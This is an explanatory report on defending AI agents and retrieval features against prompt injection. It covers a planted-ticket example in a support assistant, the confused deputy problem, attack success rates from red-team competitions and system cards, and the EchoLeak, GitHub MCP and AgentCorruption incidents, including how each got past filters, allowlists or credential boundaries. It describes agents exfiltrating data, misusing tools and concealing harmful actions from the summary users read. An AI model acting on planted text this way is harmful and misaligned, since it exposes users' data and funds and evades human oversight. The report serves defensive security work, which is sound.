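# Security controls for AI agents and retrieval features: abuse cases, deny-by-default authorisation and keeping secrets out of prompts

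## What are agents, retrieval and tool gateways, and why can planted text hijack them?

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text. It can pay a refund or send an email because developers have connected it to tools, which are named functions that the surrounding software runs on request. Many agents also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software fetches documents relevant to a request and adds them to the model's context before it answers. The context is all the text the model receives at one time, including the developers' instructions and the latest tool result.

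Such an agent reads text that strangers wrote and has permissions they lack. If a stranger's text can steer the model, the stranger can use those permissions through the agent.

### One request, step by step

For example, a shop might run a support assistant on its website. The assistant reads customers' tickets and searches the shop's help documents and past tickets. It also has three tools, which look up orders (`get_order`), issue refunds (`issue_refund`) and send emails (`send_email`). Every tool call must pass through a tool gateway, a service between the assistant and the tools. Maria, a customer with an account, writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for her money back.

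Before the model responds, software assembles its context, starting with the developers' instructions (be polite, refund damaged goods within thirty days) and a description of each tool. It then adds Maria's ticket and any passages found by retrieval. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), describes the retrieval method that most systems use. A retriever turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the context. For Maria's ticket, the search returns the refund policy and two past tickets about cracked kettles, each from a different customer.

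The model now produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its argument values:

`{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}`

At this point nothing has happened in the outside world. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The application's code reads the request, runs the operation, and sends the result back to the model with the whole conversation so far. The model may then request another tool, and the loop repeats until it makes no more requests. (Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, but their results also return to the model as text.) In the shop, the code sends the call to the gateway, which passes it to the order system, and the order record comes back. The model then requests a refund of £38, receives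 a confirmation, requests an email to Maria, and finishes.

| Step | Text that enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Instructions and tool descriptions | The shop's developers |
| Ticket | The complaint about the kettle | Maria |
| Search | Refund policy and two past tickets | Shop staff and two other customers |
| `get_order` | Order record with a delivery note | The order system, and Maria for the note |
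| `issue_refund` | Confirmation of payment | The payment system |
| `send_email` | Confirmation of sending | The mail system |

When the model generates the refund request, its context already contains text from three customers, only one of whom is connected to order 4417.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools offered by separate servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits above 400 million by July 2026. An MCP tool call has the same two parts as the one above, a name and arguments. The current version, released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), requires web requests to repeat the tool's name in a header, a labelled line ahead of the message body,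 so that a gateway can route and authorise calls without opening the body. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can distinguish a refund from an email but cannot check whether the refund is for £38 or £3,800.

### One stream of text

To mark where text came from, developers wrap each part of the context in tags that assign it a role, such as user or tool result. The roles set priority, so the developers' instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat a tool result as information, never as a command. But the tags are part of the text too. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Instructions, questions, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier output all arrive in that stream.

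Prompt injection is an attack that makes a model treat low-ranking text as if it had the authority of higher-ranking text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model themselves. For example, Maria might write in her own ticket that the assistant must ignore the refund policy and pay her double. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read later, usually while working for someone else.

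Suppose a man wrote one of the two past tickets expecting the search to find it one day. Below an ordinary complaint about a kettle, he added a paragraph worded like a notice from the shop's management, with instructions to refund his order and email customer details to an outside address. Maria has done nothing unusual and never sees the paragraph. If the model follows it, the resulting tool calls have the same form as legitimate ones.

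The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023). They built a test application on OpenAI's models with mock tools similar to the shop's: web search, reading and sending email, an address book and a simple memory. In one demonstration, instructions in an incoming email made the model look up the user's contacts and send them the planted text, which other models might then read. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. It followed instructions hidden in a web page, including some of a kind that its filter blocked when a user typed them into the chat. These demonstrations showed that retrieved text could take over an agent's tools, but did not measure how often it would. Newer models resist far more attempts. However, after 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from one assistant, the software developer Simon Willison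 (2026) remarked that such a record does not guarantee protection against a more sophisticated attacker.

SQL injection is a similar attack, in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so that the database engine never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so developers have no separate channel for data.

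Delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Ye and colleagues offer an explanation. They trained small classifiers, called role probes, on a model's internal states while it processed identical passages in different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they ran the probes on text whose style and tag disagreed, passages that sounded like a user registered mostly as user text, even inside a tool-result tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. The man's paragraph can therefore hijack the assistant from inside its label by sounding like someone the assistant obeys.

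Better training might narrow this gap, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether it could ever close it. Their argument starts from the first step inside a model, which maps every token to a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "refund" gets the same embedding whether the shop's developers or an attacker wrote it. Now let a perfect classifier guess from such an internal representation whether its source was trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

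error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). With a TV of 0.9 the best conceivable classifier still mislabels one item in twenty. The error reaches zero only when the groups do not overlap. To this Pant and colleagues add a point about training: it covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can encode the same request in endlessly many ways. They conclude that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

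The proof is weaker than its title suggests in its treatment of the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed each word with its surroundings. Pant and colleagues derive the overlap for single tokens from the fact that everyone uses the same words, but for these layers they assume it. The probe results suggest that the assumption is fair for current models. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not predict frequent failure. For a team building the shop's assistant, the list of designs that the theorem does not cover is more useful. It includes an external policy engine, a mechanism outside the model that decides whether a tool call may go ahead. Such a mechanism can check the requested refund against the order and the customer's account, without considering the tone of the man's paragraph.

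### The confused deputy

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may have what it asks for. Least privilege limits the damage when either fails by giving each program only the powers its job requires. For agents, OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has added a companion principle called "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains this as granting agents the minimum autonomy required for safe, bounded tasks.

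Authentication does little against the planted ticket. The hijacked assistant is still the shop's assistant, so when it requests the man's refund with the shop's credentials, it passes every identity check. The failure is in authorisation, and has been known since 1988 as the confused deputy problem.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote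 the records.

Hardy insists that the code that wrote the output was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra permission, which they did in a different part of the system and for a good reason. From then on, the compiler had authority from both its user and its operators, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing records without already having it.

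The support assistant fits the pattern closely. It has the shop's authority to pay refunds, and any text in its context can influence what it does, including tickets from strangers. If it could only summarise tickets, the man's paragraph could have caused nothing worse than a bad summary. The paragraph was dangerous because the assistant could call `issue_refund`, just as the danger in the compiler example came from the compiler's permission.

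The agent's problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. The compiler confused its two authorities because the system gave it no way to keep them apart, and a better design could fix that. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no repair to the model itself will reliably stop it from mixing up whose instructions it should follow. He advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. Taken literally, the rule would stop the shop's assistant from refunding Maria once the search had retrieved a stranger's ticket. A support desk cannot work like that, which is a reason to judge each tool call on its own merits instead of disabling the tools whenever a stranger's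 text appears.

### Designing for a hijacked model

Designers should therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and the limits on what it can do must hold when that happens. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises expecting that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and constraining both what the model may do and where its output may go. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

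Security teams take much of their shared vocabulary for these risks from two OWASP lists. OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. It ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means having more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario presented the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. It covers systems that act, and its codes run from ASI01 (agent goal hijack) to ASI10 (rogue agents).

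Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's LLM list more because of practitioners' judgement than because of the number of recorded cases. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not make the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to defend against it, so that few clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attack were rarer than practitioners fear.

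Three controls follow from the assumption. The first is the abuse case, a written description of how someone could make a feature do harm, such as the man's ticket. The team prepares it in advance, together with a control and a test that address it. The second is to deny by default. The gateway enforces a policy, kept outside the model, that refuses every tool call unless a rule explicitly allows it for that user, with those argument values, at that moment. The third is to keep passwords, keys and access tokens out of the context and the logs. A separate service, called a credential broker, attaches them to approved requests, so a hijacked model has no secrets to reveal. The 2026 LLM list supports the last two controls under the heading of hidden context exposure. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports the list's advice that developers should assume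 outsiders can discover the instructions and tool descriptions a model receives, store no credentials there, and never rely on that hidden text alone to control who may do what.

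## How often does planted text make an agent misuse its tools?

Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, vary with the test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that entrants in a public competition beat it in 0.5% of their attempts. When they replayed a collection of attacks that had each worked on some model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. In a separate test of very strong attacks, covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. These figures are compatible because the tests used different attacks and counted success differently, but a team that quotes one without its conditions can be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

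### What the rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Many tests also report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts, where k might be 10 or 15. For the man who planted a ticket in the shop's records, the ASR describes the chance that a single ticket works. The second measure is more relevant if he writes fifteen tickets with different wording, because he needs only one to work.

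Tests also differ in whether the attacker adapts. A fixed attacker runs through a prepared list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker rewrites the attack after seeing how the model responded. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks from 2024, were early tests of indirect injection in agents that call tools. Neither covers coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen, and neither is regularly updated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with that model in July, says that Claude models have saturated most public benchmarks, meaning they score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate one model from the next.

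Some rates are for the model alone, and others are for the model with safeguards, such as a filter that checks tool results for planted instructions. A rate describes a finished product only if it was measured with the safeguards that product uses.

A requested tool call also has to run before it can do harm. In the shop, the assistant might request the man's refund and the gateway might refuse it. A benchmark with simulated tools can count only the requests, so its rate measures how often the gateway would have to refuse a call.

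### The Gray Swan competition

Much of the public evidence comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs contests to attack AI models. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026 lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios.

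Each scenario combined an ordinary task with one place where an attacker could plausibly write, such as a product review, a code comment or a web advertisement. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Eighteen scenarios involved agents that call tools, as the shop's assistant does, fifteen involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard.

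Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They saw the whole conversation before the planted text, knew the exact action they had to provoke, and could keep trying. However, each attack had to work within a single turn, so participants could not manipulate an agent gradually. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use.

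Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden, so a language model graded the agent's final answer for signs of what had happened. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users tend to read only the final answer. A log of tool calls usually exists, but its length and complexity make it very hard for a person to inspect. In the shop, staff might catch a wrongful refund that the assistant mentions, but they have no reason to look for one that it leaves out.

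Of the 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. If only submissions count as attempts, the overall success rate rises to 12.8%.

The rates are also lower because an attack had to stay hidden to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final answer, giving the 8.5% rate. For Opus 4.5, 24% of harmful actions passed that check, so its 0.5% rate implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. The higher figures are a better starting point for a shop that wants to know how often its assistant would try to pay a stranger.

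Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.82%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). More capable models were not reliably safer, since the correlation between capability and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, score about the same on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

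They also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest, but the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. An attacker who can break a strong model can therefore break weaker ones with little extra work. One family of nearly identical texts, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The most successful strategy overall was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a model identifies the speaker more by style than by label.

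### What fifteen attempts achieve

Newer models resist planted text much better. Gray Swan and its partners have since built a benchmark from 28 new scenarios where the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as destroying data or sending money. It replays 1,130 attacks that were selected because they worked across many models, and doesn't adapt them to the model being tested. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services.

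| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts of any model tested. The best result from another company was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. A single attempt succeeded more often against GPT 5.6 Sol than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, although the conditions favoured its competitors in one respect, because their public services may include safeguards.

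The last column treats attempts as independent, like rolls of a die. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5, p is 0.002 and k is 15, which gives 3.0%. The measured figure is 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even a true rate of 0.15% per attempt, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is larger for GPT 5.6 Sol, and larger still in the test of Opus 4.5 that The Decoder covered. In that test, a rate of 4.7% per attempt would give a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 63%.

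The formula's estimate is too high because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. That is about 15 successes in 200 attempts (7.5%) in that scenario, and none in the other 2,600 attempts. Repeated attempts soon break the weak scenario, after which further attempts add little to the number of scenarios broken.

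The same pattern could explain the benchmark result. If attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time in one of the 28 scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% within fifteen, close to what Anthropic measured.

An average is therefore a poor guide to any particular product. The shop's assistant is one scenario, and it could be the weak one. A determined attacker may also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because people learn from each failure instead of working through a fixed list of attacks.

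### Where the agent works, and what protects it

The setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who refine their attacks. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves with practice. In the browser test, the attackers were professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. The figures below are success rates per attempt with extended reasoning switched on.

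| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards | Scenarios where Opus 5 alone failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 |

The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use but only 10 in the browser, so the last column can't be used to rank the settings by danger. The safeguards also differed between settings. The coding and computer use tests used probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test used Anthropic's auto mode, which checks incoming content and also uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

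Opus 5 improved on its predecessor in every test, but the ranking of the other models changes with the test. Claude Mythos 5 was second only to Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts, but in the browser 29.7% of attempts against it succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the benchmark, at 5.9%, but was the most robust model in the browser without safeguards, at 0.93%. A team that picked Mythos 5 for a browsing agent because of its benchmark score would have chosen badly, unless it also used the safeguards. With auto mode on, the attack success rate against Mythos 5 also fell to 0%.

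These attackers were not equally adaptive. In the coding test, Shade had been tuned on earlier models before Anthropic ran it against the newer ones. For computer use, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. Anthropic had also run live bug bounties for earlier models, in which people attacked those models directly, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card. The coding rates in particular might be higher against an attacker who had practised on Opus 5 itself.

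The Decoder covered the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5 had zero failures with auto mode on. Without safeguards, it failed in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and a team that builds its own agent on the model should expect a failure rate closer to that unless it adds equivalent protection.

Zero successes in 1,290 attempts also does not rule out a low success rate. By a common rule of thumb, zero successes in n independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, which here is 0.23%. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the number of independent trials is closer to 129 and the limit rises to about 2.3%. Even 2.3% would be a large improvement on 31.5%, and the improvement came partly from blocking tool calls outside the model.

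### Newer models and other companies

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. However, it also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions hidden in text that users paste into their own messages. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing this as a regression from Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but found no figure for its size.

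If one of the shop's staff pastes a customer's email into a chat and asks for a summary, the email arrives inside the employee's own message. The model then has only the wording to distinguish the request from the customer's text, whereas an email fetched by a tool would arrive labelled as a tool result. Software can create the same problem if it inserts retrieved tickets into the user's message instead of returning them as tool results. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the behaviour among those developers may observe and directs them to mark pasted text. Marking may help, but the mark is itself text in the same message.

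Anthropic's other recent releases continue the trend. According to Digital Matters, Opus 5.5 tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest injection success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work and one a busy support desk might choose. The card for Fable 5.2, released in November, also has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

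Buyers have less information about other companies' models. VentureBeat wrote that the card for Opus 4.8 separated injection results by setting and that other developers' cards did not. Outside testers provide some of the missing information. In another article, VentureBeat described a jailbreak test by the security company Promptfoo, in which the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation. It noted that OpenAI's own card had no equivalent figures. In a jailbreak, users themselves persuade a model to break its rules, so the test provides little evidence about planted text.

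Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest thing to a common scale, but the comparison in the Opus 5 card includes GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are also not directly comparable, because the attacks came from a competition in which participants had targeted that model. A team choosing between the current flagship models would have to run its own tests.

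### Cheaper models

A June 2026 paper on ScopeGate, a control for tool calls, measured how often 27 models attempted a call they should not have made. Cheap models did so in 60.3% of trials on average, and flagship models in 18.9%.

Even the flagship average is nearly a hundred times Opus 5's single-attempt score of 0.2% on the Gray Swan benchmark. The choice of models and tasks could produce a gap that large, so the two sets of figures should not be combined. The sweep counts attempted calls, so even an agent with a high attempt rate would issue no refunds if a gateway refused those calls. The two group averages are also a poor guide to any one model.

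Less capable models seem to be more vulnerable, but the size of the difference is less certain. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol, the most capable version of GPT 5.6, failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, against 30.4% and 43.9% for the two other versions, Terra and Luna. In the competition, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 1.3%, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 5 is an exception, since its browser result was better than those of larger models from the same company. A team that switches to a cheaper model should therefore repeat its injection tests.

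### From a success rate to a number of incidents

A rate per attempt gives a number of incidents only in combination with the number of attacks:

successes per day = documents read × share of documents that carry an attack × success rate per attack

If a service's agents read a million documents a day, and every document carried an attack as good as those in the Gray Swan benchmark, a 0.2% success rate would mean 2,000 successful attacks a day. Real traffic would contain far fewer attacks. The table shows how the number of successful attacks changes with the share of planted documents, using the single-attempt rates for Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

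| Documents that carry an attack | Attacks per day | Successes at 0.2% | Successes at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 a day | 31 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 every 5 days | 3 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 every 50 days | 1 every 3 days |

So a team with an excellent model and few attackers could still expect several successful attacks a year. These estimates could be too high or too low. Real attackers know less about the system than the competition's participants did, which lowers their chances. But an attacker who finds text that works can reuse it, and Anthropic points out that a single attack on a public page can compromise any agent that reads the page.

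Whether one successful attack every 50 days is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only writes summaries would produce about seven misleading ones a year, but if an agent can issue refunds of any size, a single successful attack could cost more than the feature saves.

### Why recorded incidents are few

OWASP acknowledges that recorded incidents alone would not put prompt injection in its top ten. This is the best evidence for sceptics, who can argue that if planted text hijacked agents so easily, incident databases would be full of cases, since so many companies now run agents. OWASP attributes the low count to good defences.

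Test results support part of this reply. Anthropic's safeguards reduced successful browser attacks on Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero, so a well-defended product could face many attacks and have nothing to report. But the reply assumes that good defences are common, and the 27-model sweep is a reason to doubt that. If cheap models attempt the misuse in about 60% of trials, products that run them without strict controls should often fail when attacked. If attacks were common, those products would have a steady flow of incidents.

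Some successes probably go unnoticed. In the Gray Swan competition, about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions and a quarter of Opus 4.5's passed the check on the final answer. These shares may be high for ordinary crime because participants were trying to hide their attacks, though criminals have the same motive. Even when the shop finds a wrongful refund, staff may record it as fraud or a software fault and never trace it to a paragraph in an old ticket. If a quarter to a half of successes stay hidden, the true number is about 1.3 to 2 times the visible one. That undercount matters, but it would not turn a handful of cases into a large number unless victims also miss most of the attacks that leave visible signs.

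The most likely explanation is that few people have tried so far, perhaps because most agents have had little worth stealing. Incident counts reflect all three factors in the formula above multiplied together, while benchmarks measure only the last, so a low count is compatible with a high success rate if only a tiny share of documents contain planted text. A low count is good evidence that a typical agent is not under constant attack today, but weak evidence about next year. Attackers can plant far more text without any change in the models, and they will have more reason to as agents control more money and data.

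If OWASP is right that good defences keep the count low, well-defended systems should be refusing many injected tool calls. This could be checked in gateway logs that record each refused call and the documents in the model's context at the time. Databases of completed incidents omit these refusals.

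## What went wrong in real attacks on agents and retrieval systems?

Security researchers demonstrated three of the best-documented attacks on agents. EchoLeak took data from Microsoft's office assistant, a second attack exposed private code on GitHub, and AgentCorruption spread across Amazon's platform for running agents. Criminals carried out the fourth attack, stealing $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, but what they did with Binance's own AI tool is much less clear.

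### EchoLeak: one email, no click

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Like the shop's assistant, it uses retrieval, so any email an employee receives can end up in the model's context. In January 2025 Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, told Microsoft that an outsider could use this to steal data with a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the patch in May and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June.

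The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the assistant. The employee does not have to open it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question. The search picks out the email as relevant and adds it to the context, next to confidential material from the employee's own files.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes a web address with confidential text attached to it.
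4. The employee's browser requests that address while it displays the answer, and the text travels with the request to the attacker's server.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which clicking a link sends the data out. EchoLeak needed no click because it used the address of an image, and browsers load images automatically.

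In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past each of Microsoft's defences along this path. A classifier that checked incoming text for planted instructions missed these. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but not links written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from a list of approved addresses, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere on request. Although the list denied by default, it failed because this service could pass requests on to servers that the list would have refused.

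Copilot had the employee's permission to read and used no tool to send anything, so a gateway that checked every tool call would have found only a legitimate search. The same weakness could affect a version of the shop's assistant that only summarises tickets. If the page that displays the summaries loads images from any address, a planted ticket could send out other customers' details without the assistant issuing a refund or sending an email. The missing control was a check on the answer that would block every outside address except those on an approved list with no forwarding services.

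The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously. Customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft runs Copilot as a service, and little to inspect, because a victim would have clicked nothing and lost no files. The lack of evidence is reassuring, but it probably depends on what Microsoft could see in its own records.

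### GitHub: one token for every repository

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Its MCP server lets an agent read and change them on a user's behalf. In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company, showed that text in a public repository could make an agent reveal the contents of private ones.

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that exploits this, using an account with private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. It planted instructions in an issue in the public repository. When the user's agent looked through the issues, it read the planted one, fetched data from the private repositories and put the data in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. Anyone, including the attacker, could read it there.

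The agent could do this because the server worked through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. One access token gave it access to every repository the user could open. The user might at another time have wanted the agent to read an issue, read a private file or open a pull request, and the harm came only from combining these calls. Invariant Labs calls such a sequence a "toxic agent flow", and found this one with an automated analyser.

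In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs call the problem architectural; GitHub had no bug to patch. They say that developers can avoid it by checking and approving each action, but suspect that many choose "always allow" instead. This seems likely, because a developer who delegates issues to an agent does so to avoid reading them, and the harmful request differs from the others only in the name of the repository.

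In August 2025 GitHub (2025) added a partial safeguard to the version of the server that it hosts. The server now scans the inputs of tool calls to public repositories and, if it detects a secret such as an access key, blocks the call unless the user chooses to proceed. This would stop an agent from pasting a recognisable key into a pull request, but private source code or a salary figure would get through because neither looks like a key. A token limited to the repository in use would have prevented the whole leak, because GitHub would have refused the agent's request for the private files even if the agent had followed the planted issue.

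Willison explains EchoLeak with what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The GitHub agent had all three as well. Removing any one of them stops the theft, but the easiest one to remove differs between the two products. Copilot's users rarely need an answer to load images from unknown servers, so Microsoft could block those images with little disruption. A coding agent has to publish its work, so it is better to restrict the private data it can reach.

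### AgentCorruption: one chat message, every agent in the account

On 8 October 2026 Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that secures AI agents, published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS platform where companies run their agents. The attack began with one message to one agent and ended with control over the others in the same account and region. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* page credits the main report to Tamir Ishay Sharbat and Lana Salameh. Two companion posts cover the stolen credentials and their permissions.

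*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the findings, describes how researchers built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own cloud credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The attack worked just as well with a tool for running system commands.

The agent could obtain those credentials from a metadata service, a common feature of cloud computing. Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine, where the service gives temporary credentials to the software inside so that developers do not have to store permanent passwords in their code. This design is reasonable when the developers' code decides what to request, but an agent with a web tool may make requests for whoever is talking to it. Zenity blamed the platform rather than any tool, because every tool that can send outbound traffic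 can reach the service.

The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, so the researchers no longer needed the agent. Their access now depended on the agent's role, the set of permissions attached to it. AWS's default role covered AgentCore resources across the region, not just the agent that held it.

| What the default role allowed | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| List log groups | Found every agent in the region and the identifiers of their memory stores |
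| Read stored software packages | Downloaded the agents' source code |
| Call other agents | Reached internal agents that were never meant to be public |
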